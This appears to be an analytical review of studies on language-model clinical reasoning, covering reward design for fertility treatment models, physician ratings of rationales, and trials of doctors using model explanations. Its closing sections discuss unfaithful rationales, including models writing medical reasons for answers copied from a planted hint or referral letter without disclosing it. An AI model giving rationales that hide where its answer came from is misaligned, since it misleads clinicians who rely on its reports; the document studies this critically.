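*Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, had tested this method on 200 cases. Two blinded specialists rated the reasoning from 1 to 5. Its clinical accuracy averaged 4.18 when the prompt included the six cases, 3.91 with five brief examples chosen at random, and 3.85 with no examples. In one case, both partners carried a disease gene and needed their embryos tested. Without the six cases, the model reasoned that ordinary IVF would be enough because the man's sperm was normal. But the test requires injecting a sperm directly into the egg, to keep stray DNA out of the sample.

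So a few carefully written expert rationales can improve a model's reasoning, although the six cases were both more detailed and more varied than the random ones, and either difference could explain the gain. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in the companion study, so the ratings don't directly measure the quality of GPT-4o's reasoning.

The main study compared four methods, all based on an 8-billion-parameter medical model. SFT trained it on the rationales and decisions together, and the other three methods started from the SFT model. One added two treatment guidelines to the prompt, with an instruction to use them only when unsure. As Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the study, DPO used the recorded decision and its rationale as the preferred answer and the SFT model's own answer as the rejected one. GRPO used the reward

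$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{treatment}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{protocol}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

The first three terms are 1 if the model's choice matches the record and 0 otherwise. The dose term is 1 if the dose is within 25 units of the recorded one, 0.5 if it is within 50, and 0 otherwise. An answer with the right type and treatment, the wrong protocol, and a dose 40 units off earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6, regardless of its reasoning.

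These are the results on 821 test records, in per cent except for the last row:

| | SFT | Guidelines in prompt | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility correct | 92.6 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| Treatment correct | 73.8 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| Protocol correct | 63.7 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| Average of these three | 76.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Initial diagnosis at least partly correct | 87.5 | 87.2 | 41.3 | 89.4 |
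| Initial diagnosis fully correct | 16.1 | 16.1 | 4.6 | 20.3 |
| Average error in the dose (units) | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

GRPO had the best average, but it beat SFT by less than half a point. Its 2.7-point lead in choosing treatments wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it was slightly worse than SFT on protocols and doses. Its largest gain was in fully correct initial diagnoses, which the reward didn't count.

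DPO more than halved the share of initial diagnoses that were at least partly correct. One possible reason is that in 300 of the 1,678 training cases, the SFT model had already made the right treatment choices, so DPO was training the model away from good answers.

### Two specialists and 100 patients

Two specialists in reproductive medicine, both co-authors of the study, read the SFT and GRPO answers for 100 patients. They rated three qualities from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations, meaning wrong or irrelevant information in the reasoning.

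| | SFT | GRPO | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 | .07 |
| Feasibility of the treatment | 4.21 | 4.09 | .06 |
| Accuracy of the diagnosis | 4.04 | 3.99 | .21 |
| Answers flagged for hallucination | 18.5% | 15% | – |

An adjusted P value of .07 means that, after allowing for the three comparisons, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The usual threshold for significance is 5%. In their preprint, Liu and colleagues reported adjusted values of .048 for reasoning and .045 for feasibility, and wrote that clinicians "consistently prefer" the SFT model. The average ratings are the same in both versions, so a modest change in the statistical analysis was enough to make both results nonsignificant. In the published version, they call the findings exploratory.

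The specialists also picked the best of three answers for each patient: the SFT answer, the GRPO answer and the treatment plan in the patient's chart, with reasoning that GPT-4o had drafted and specialists had edited. They chose the SFT answer in 51.2% of judgements, the GRPO answer in 26.2% and the charted plan in 22.6%. In the judgements where they chose one of the models' answers, they preferred SFT to GRPO by 66% to 34% (P < .001).

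Most of this margin comes from one specialist, who preferred SFT to GRPO 77.5% of the time. The other preferred SFT 54% of the time, which is close to chance. With only two raters, the P value is weak evidence of what a third specialist would choose.

The specialists hardly agreed on the ratings either. They gave the same score 41% of the time and were within one point of each other 93.7% of the time. But 62% of all their scores were 4, 24% were 5 and 14% were 3. Two people who gave scores at random in those proportions would match about 46% of the time (0.62² + 0.24² + 0.14²) and be within a point of each other about 93% of the time. (The radiologists' ratings of rationales for Alzheimer's patients also mostly averaged above 4.)

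Weighted kappa was 0.05, barely above chance. Liu and colleagues note that kappa is unreliable when scores are bunched together, as they were here, and give more weight to two other agreement measures, which were 0.26 and 0.32. The lower figure is calculated as if raters used all five scores equally and would therefore agree by chance 20% of the time. But the two raters almost never gave a 1 or a 2, and the same formula gives about 0.12 for three scores.

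Of the 67 hallucination flags, 55 were for harmless additions, such as an invented breast cyst. Two were for errors that might lead to unnecessary tests or worry, and ten were for claims that could cause real harm if a doctor acted on them. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither model is ready for clinical use.

### Why the SFT answers may have won

Liu and colleagues use the term "alignment paradox" for training that raises a model's automatic scores but makes its answers worse in doctors' judgment. They suggest that the GRPO-trained model's reasoning got worse because the reward did not depend on it.

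Other experiments have also found that rewarding only the final answer can make a model more accurate but worse at using evidence. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), this kind of reward raised a small model's accuracy from 31% to 79%, but its score for identifying the right evidence fell from 0.35 to 0.18. *MedAgent-R1* reports that the same kind of reward raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, while the share of claims that lacked a citation or went beyond the cited evidence rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When correct answers were rewarded only if their citations supported every claim, that share fell to 4.7% and accuracy did not fall.

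The infertility study offers weaker support for this explanation. The gap in reasoning was 0.09 of a point, and the specialists flagged fewer hallucinations in GRPO's answers than in SFT's. Liu and colleagues also cite GRPO's poorer results for patients who needed sperm injection. Among those who needed the standard form, the share identified fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, a drop of about nine patients out of 96. But this drop is a loss of accuracy, so it isn't evidence that accuracy and reasoning quality moved in opposite directions.

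Ratings and accuracy can also improve together. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, trained a reward model to apply psychiatrists' criteria for accuracy, clarity and organisation. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on difficult psychiatric questions rose from 28.3% to 32.4%. Three blinded clinicians compared the model's rationales for 521 questions before and after training. They found fewer clinical errors in the trained model's rationales in 49% of cases and more in 22%. Average ratings rose even where both versions chose a wrong answer.

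But the clinicians applied the same criteria the reward model had learned, and they didn't rate a model trained only on final answers. The result therefore doesn't show that rewarding the reasoning prevented a decline.

Alternatively, the specialists may have preferred familiar wording. The SFT model was trained to imitate rationales modelled on expert physicians' write-ups, and GRPO may have moved it away from that style. However, the reasoning attached to the charted plans came from the same procedure, and the specialists chose those plans least often. A preference for that style therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the models' answers may have been more complete.

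The charted plans' poor ratings also cast doubt on the automatic score, which measures agreement with the chart and would therefore give a charted plan full marks. The feasibility ratings were almost unrelated to whether the model had matched the chart. SFT plans with exactly the charted dose averaged 4.23 for feasibility, and those with a different dose averaged 4.19. For GRPO, the figures were 4.07 and 4.10.

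Several plans may be reasonable for the same patient, and the chart records only one. If so, a half-point lead in matching the chart is weak evidence of quality, and there isn't much of a paradox to explain. Neither the automatic score nor the ratings took into account whether the patients had a baby, so the study can't show whose preferred plans were better for them.

Chance and one specialist's taste could together account for most of the result. Deteriorating reasoning is a plausible explanation given the other experiments, but this one doesn't establish it. A stronger test would use perhaps a dozen specialists and several training runs of each method. Some raters could see only the treatment plans, and others could see both models' reasoning rewritten in the same style. If GRPO's answers lost only when raters saw the original reasoning, wording would be the likely cause.

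### Imitating expert case conferences

Since 1923, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case conferences in which a physician receives a description of a difficult case and argues towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues. The physician usually doesn't know the answer, so these discussions are one of the few large sources of expert rationales that don't work backward from it.

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built Dr. CaBot, a system that imitates expert diagnosticians. It needs no further training of the underlying model, which was OpenAI's o3 in most experiments. The system converts a new case description into a vector and finds the two most similar descriptions among more than 6,000 past cases. By default, it considers only cases published since 2000 and within two years of the new one. It puts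 the experts' discussions of those two cases into the prompt and instructs the model to reproduce their style.

For the retired teacher, the model might retrieve discussions of two earlier patients with slow memory loss and imitate how the experts ruled out other causes. It can then search 1.6 million medical journal abstracts up to 25 times before writing its own discussion with citations. The prompt discourages bullet points and closing summaries because the published discussions don't have them. In the video version, the narrator says "uh" and "um".

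Five internal medicine physicians, three of them still in training, read 31 pairs of discussions, each with one by CaBot and one by the journal's expert. They correctly identified who had written a text in 16 of 62 cases, or 26%. Buckley and colleagues conclude that the physicians couldn't tell the texts apart. But guessing would give about 50%, so the physicians apparently did notice a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. One wrote that CaBot's text had "human speech patterns" and that the expert's had "AI speech patterns". (A physician who mislabels one text in a pair will normally mislabel the other, so there were really only about 31 independent judgements. Even so, 26% is clearly below chance.)

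The physicians also rated 44 of the texts, still without knowing who had written them. CaBot scored higher than the experts for overall quality, justification of each diagnosis, citations and how well the text would engage a learner. This is good evidence that physicians approve of such rationales. It doesn't show how much the two retrieved discussions contribute, because nobody rated the same system without them. CaBot answered more text-based benchmark questions correctly than o3 alone (81% against 76%), but its literature search may explain the difference. CaBot found the right citation for a medical claim 54% of the time, compared with 27% for o3 alone.

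The ratings also do not show how CaBot reached its diagnoses. The physicians saw a text written to resemble an expert's argument and could not see o3's own reasoning.

In a separate test on 72 referral letters for patients with rare, undiagnosed diseases, CaBot named the right category of disease for 69% of patients. In a subset of 26 patients whose letters didn't mention the diagnosis, it did so for only 38%. Those cases may have been harder, but CaBot may also have relied on referring doctors' suggestions when letters included them, as the model did with the letter from the teacher's family doctor.

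### What raters reward

A preference for one rationale over another doesn't show what the rater liked about it. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) tried to identify what raters liked, using two public datasets of people's comparisons of chatbot answers. They kept the questions that called for reasoning, mostly in mathematics and logic, and scored the answers on twelve attributes. They then trained a model to predict people's choices from these scores and used a method called SHAP to calculate how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

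SHAP averages an attribute's effect over every order in which the attributes could be added. Suppose the model gives a rationale a 50% chance of winning with no information about it, 60% given only that it is correct, 55% given only that it is plausible, and 75% given both. Correctness adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its contribution is 15 points. Plausibility adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its contribution is 10.

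Three language models scored the attributes in both datasets, and three of the researchers scored a sample. This gave eight lists of the five most influential attributes.

| Attribute | What a high score means | Lists that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Every step and answer is right | 8 |
| Completeness | No necessary step or evidence is missing | 7 |
| Informativeness | It adds relevant detail | 7 (2 negative) |
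| Plausibility | It sounds right, whether or not it is true | 5 |
| Conciseness | It is as short as it can be without losing information | 5 (2 negative) |
| Arithmetic accuracy | The calculations are right | 3 |
| Source consistency | It doesn't contradict the question | 2 (both negative) |
| Self-consistency | It doesn't contradict itself | 1 |
| Repetition | It doesn't repeat itself needlessly | 1 |
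| Faithfulness | The model's computation or the evidence supports it | 1 |
| Hallucination | It doesn't bring in outside information | 0 |
| Grammar | It is clear and well written | 0 |

"Negative" means that a higher score made people less likely to choose the rationale. People probably don't actually prefer rationales that contradict the question. Both results come from the smaller dataset, which had only 80 questions, so they may be noise.

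Li and colleagues conclude that correctness, plausibility and completeness matter most. Plausibility is a worry because their definition doesn't consider whether the rationale is true. Faithfulness hardly appears, but the scorers saw only the text, so they could check a rationale against the evidence but not against what the model had computed. The attributes that predict people's choices also may not have caused them. The people choosing were ordinary users judging mostly mathematics and logic, so specialists reading about patients may weigh the attributes differently.

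Physicians can judge an answer's writing separately from its medical content when researchers ask about each. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) collected 5,600 physician scores of two models' reasoning about 40 rare cases, with progressively more of the important clues removed. With the fewest clues, the average score for diagnostic precision fell to 0.45 out of 1, while GPT-4o-mini's score for communication was still 0.88. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.48, so asking only which answer was best would have hidden the differences between them.

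The physicians in this study also agreed well, with a reliability of 0.80. Each case had a known diagnosis, and the answers ranged from right to clearly wrong. The fertility specialists had a harder task because most of the answers they read were acceptable and there was often no single right plan.

Automated judges were a poor substitute for the physicians. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of 142 answers that the physicians had failed, although its prompt included the correct diagnosis. In the companion infertility study, GPT-4o's average scores for all three kinds of prompt were between 3.96 and 4.00, so they did not reflect the differences that the specialists saw.

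Blinding also can't correct for how researchers choose the cases. In *MedGuideX* (2026), two physicians compared a 9-billion-parameter model's reasoning with GPT-5's on 30 cases without knowing which model had produced which reasoning. But the researchers had picked cases where both models were right and the smaller model's rationales already looked better on the qualities the physicians would rate. They disclose this and say the preferences apply only to the selected cases.

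## Studies of clinicians deciding with model explanations

A doctor can rate a rationale highly and still decide no better after reading it. To find out whether rationales improve decisions, researchers have to give them to some doctors and not to others, then compare how many diagnoses each group gets right.

### Radiologists with and without reasons

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

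Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without a language model. Each of the other three received advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
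|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no advice, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the step-by-step format produced a statistically significant gain over no advice. It beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so their opinions alone would not have revealed the difference.

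Spitzer and colleagues also measured how often the radiologists followed GPT-4, meaning that their answer matched its diagnosis (or the first one on its list). These are the percentages:

| GPT-4's advice | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2 | 75.0 | 94.0 |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0 | 63.3 | – |
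| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6 | 80.0 | 30.4 |

Whether the diagnosis was right mattered much more than whether the explanation was right. In the plain and list formats, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was also wrong. One would expect the opposite if they were using the explanation as a check. But these rows compare small groups of different patients. GPT-4 was wrong about only five patients in the plain format, seven in the list format and four in the step-by-step format.

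The list did not protect radiologists well from errors. The first listed diagnosis was wrong for seven patients, and for three of them the right one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

### Where the gain came from

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. This fits the comparison with the list but not the one with the plain diagnosis, because radiologists followed about 28% of the wrong diagnoses when they were given plainly and 30% when they came with step-by-step reasoning.

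The published percentages and group sizes make it possible to work out where the 7.2 points came from. They imply that radiologists followed about 92.4% of the correct diagnoses in the step-by-step format and 88.9% in the plain format. GPT-4 was right about 16 patients in the first format and 15 in the second. Out of 20 patients, the average radiologist therefore got

$$16 \times 0.924 = 14.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 15 \times 0.889 = 13.3$$

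right by following correct advice. The difference is about 1.45 patients, or 7.2 percentage points, which is the whole advantage. Roughly 4.4 of those points come from GPT-4 being right about one more patient, and the other 2.8 from radiologists following correct advice more readily. Better detection of GPT-4's errors seems to have contributed almost nothing.

GPT-4's accuracy in the two formats differs by a single patient, so another run of the same prompts could have removed the difference or reversed it. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two. They also looked only at patients for whom correctness was the same in all three formats, apparently eight of the 20. Accuracy on these was 77.6% without advice, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis,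 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, which had no significant advantage. (The published sentence is garbled and gives two figures for the plain diagnosis, but this is the reading that makes sense.)

Spitzer and colleagues fairly object that this comparison leaves out the patients for whom the advice made the most difference. But this also means the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of reading explanations from the effect of getting better diagnoses. A cleaner experiment would give every group the same diagnoses and change only the explanation.

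The experiment is still good evidence that radiologists did better with this kind of advice than alone. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and it was already more accurate by itself than any of the four groups, so the radiologists in the step-by-step group would have done better on average by copying its answer every time.

### Names first, reasons later

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, came closer to separating the effect of seeing a model's diagnoses from the effect of seeing its reasons. Twenty-eight physicians at a hospital in Chengdu each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They answered three times for each patient, first after reading the admission record, again after seeing ten candidate diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 without reasons, and finally after reading o1's step-by-step reasoning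 and analysis.

The physicians' scores rose significantly when they saw the list of candidates (P = .006). Seeing the reasoning as well did not significantly improve them further. The gains were among junior doctors and specialists in other fields, who had scored well below the haematologists at first. After they saw the list, their scores no longer differed significantly from the haematologists'.

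This result may differ from that of the radiology experiment, where a list helped least, because the main difficulty with a rare disease is often thinking of it at all. One of the diseases was POEMS syndrome, which combines nerve damage, enlarged organs, hormone problems, an abnormal blood protein and skin changes. A physician who sees the name on a list may realise at once that the patient fits, and can supply the reasons from memory.

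The result doesn't show that o1's reasoning was useless. The physicians always read it last, after committing to two answers, whereas Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists saw the diagnosis and the reasoning together before answering. With 28 physicians, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. No group reviewed the record a second time without help, so some of the improvement at the second step may have come from thinking about the patient for longer.

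Yu and colleagues also warn that o1 misled physicians when its list lacked the right diagnosis, and that showing them the reasoning didn't help. The odds of a physician failing to improve were about 46 times higher with such a list, and 54 times higher after the reasoning was shown, though the confidence intervals run from about 6 or 7 into the thousands. But an answer counted as improved only if it contained the correct diagnosis, which a list without that diagnosis was unlikely to provide. A physician who ignored the list and kept the original answer also counted as a failure. So these figures mostly show that a bad list doesn't help, and are weak evidence of how often it does harm.

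### Suggestions that doctors could not see

Doctors and models can make the same mistake independently, so a match between their answers doesn't prove that the doctor relied on the model. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, dealt with this by generating suggestions in every consultation and hiding them in some.

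Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations on deliberately difficult cases, with GPT-4o playing the patients. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an assistant listened to the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief rationales, as well as suggested questions and examinations. At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

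With the assistant, the correct diagnosis was among the three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases. The doctors' first choice was also right more often with the assistant (57.0% compared with 47.8%), but that difference was not significant.

The next table shows the share of consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion. The percentages for correct suggestions are calculated from the published counts, assuming that every suggestion not classed as wrong was correct.

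| Assistant's suggestion | Visible to the doctor | Hidden from the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82% (73 of 89) | 64% (47 of 73) |
| Wrong | 57% (29 of 51) | 40% (19 of 47) |

Without seeing the assistant's suggestions, doctors made decisions that matched 40% of the wrong ones. Showing a wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by about 17 points, which suggests over-reliance but was not statistically significant (P = .09). Showing a correct suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points. If these estimates are roughly right, doctors moved towards the assistant's suggestion about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. They still benefited on balance because the assistant was right more often than not.

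The radiology experiment had no hidden suggestions for comparison. Some of the radiologists who appeared to follow GPT-4's wrong diagnoses would probably have made the same mistakes on their own, but without that comparison nobody knows how many.

The benefit may be smaller in an ordinary clinic. Doctors working without the assistant in the trial couldn't look anything up, and the researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Every doctor who saw suggestions also saw the rationales, so the trial can't show what effect, if any, the rationales had on over-reliance.

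### Good arguments for wrong answers

In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, Song and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases with help from GPT-5 or GPT-4o, and scored the quality of the models' rationales, according to AuntMinnie's news report *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if readers accepted 40% of wrong suggestions with weaker rationales, the second odds ratio implies they would accept about 53% with better ones.

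A 50-year-old woman with a lump on the front of her chest had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lung. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma and supported this with a good description of the scan, rated 4 out of 5. Four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. For another patient, a man with diabetes and a fungal infection of the lung, the model was right and its rationale scored 5. Three of the five readers had started with the wrong diagnosis, and all five ended with the right one.

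The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so the odds ratios may partly reflect differences between the cases. A wrong diagnosis that nearly fits the scan is easier to argue for and harder to reject, even without a rationale. Still, these results and those of Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers don't reliably use explanations to tell right advice from wrong. In the chest study, a good explanation seems to have made readers more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

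The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about half as high for readers with more expertise, AuntMinnie reports. An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), found a similar pattern with suggestions that readers believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also did much worse with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

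Teaching doctors about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They could consult GPT-4o about six invented patients, but the researchers planted serious errors in the advice given to one group. That group scored significantly lower than the other.

### Little evidence from routine care

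None of these doctors were treating the patients they diagnosed. Spitzer and colleagues leave field experiments to future research. It is hard to find studies of deployed systems that vary the explanation or measure its effect on decisions.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026) describes a model used in real hospitals to check radiology reports for errors and explain any it found. Three radiologists rated the explanations 4.57 out of 5 on average. They rated explanations of factual errors, such as confusing left and right, slightly higher than explanations of errors in interpretation. But these ratings don't show whether the explanations led anyone to correct a report or kept them from making a bad correction.

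### How an unfaithful rationale can help

Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that models' explanations may be unfaithful, and say that unfaithful explanations do little to help verify a model's reasoning. But a doctor usually wants to verify the diagnosis, and an unfaithful explanation can help with that.

Suppose a model diagnoses the retired teacher with Alzheimer's disease and writes that she can no longer manage her money. The neurologist sees in her record that she still does, and rejects the diagnosis. The claim is about the patient, so the neurologist can check it without knowing anything about the model, including whether the claim influenced the diagnosis or was added afterwards.

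*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) reports that an AI's explanation can lead people with no medical training to the right answer even when the AI's own answer is wrong. On some tasks that both the people and the AI had gotten wrong, the people switched to the correct answer after reading the AI's explanation.

A rationale works as a check only if wrong diagnoses come with worse rationales than right ones. If 80 of 100 diagnoses are right, and the neurologist notices a flaw in 10% of the rationales for right diagnoses and 60% of those for wrong ones, she will notice flaws in 8 rationales for right diagnoses and 12 for wrong ones. A diagnosis is then right 40% of the time (8 of 20) when she notices a flaw in its rationale and 90% of the time (72 of 80) when she doesn't, so the patients she gives extra scrutiny are the ones more likely to have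 been misdiagnosed.

Suppose a model's diagnoses are right 80% of the time, and its rationales for wrong diagnoses are so convincing that a clinician notices flaws in only 10% of them, the same share as for right diagnoses. A diagnosis is then 80% likely to be right whether or not she notices a flaw, so the rationale doesn't help her decide whether to trust it, although it may still persuade her. Kwon and colleagues' results for Alzheimer's patients suggest that this is a real danger, since three quarters of the rationales they examined for wrong diagnoses were medically correct.

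Faithfulness matters when the doctor needs to know where the diagnosis came from, but it doesn't affect this calculation. The planted-hint tests showed that models can write medical reasons for an answer they took from the hint.

Suppose that, after reviewing the teacher's findings, the neurologist considers mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease equally likely. The family doctor, who is right 80% of the time in such cases, wrote in a letter that it is mild cognitive impairment, so the neurologist should now be 80% confident in that diagnosis. The model, which is also right 80% of the time, gives the same diagnosis with a rationale about schooling and independence. If the model reached its diagnosis independently of the letter, the odds would rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the neurologist could be 94% confident. But if the model copied the letter, its agreement adds no evidence,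 and she should remain 80% confident.

The clinician can't find the mistake by checking the rationale against the record, because every statement in the rationale is true. A faithful rationale would have mentioned the letter, so she would have known not to count the family doctor's opinion twice.
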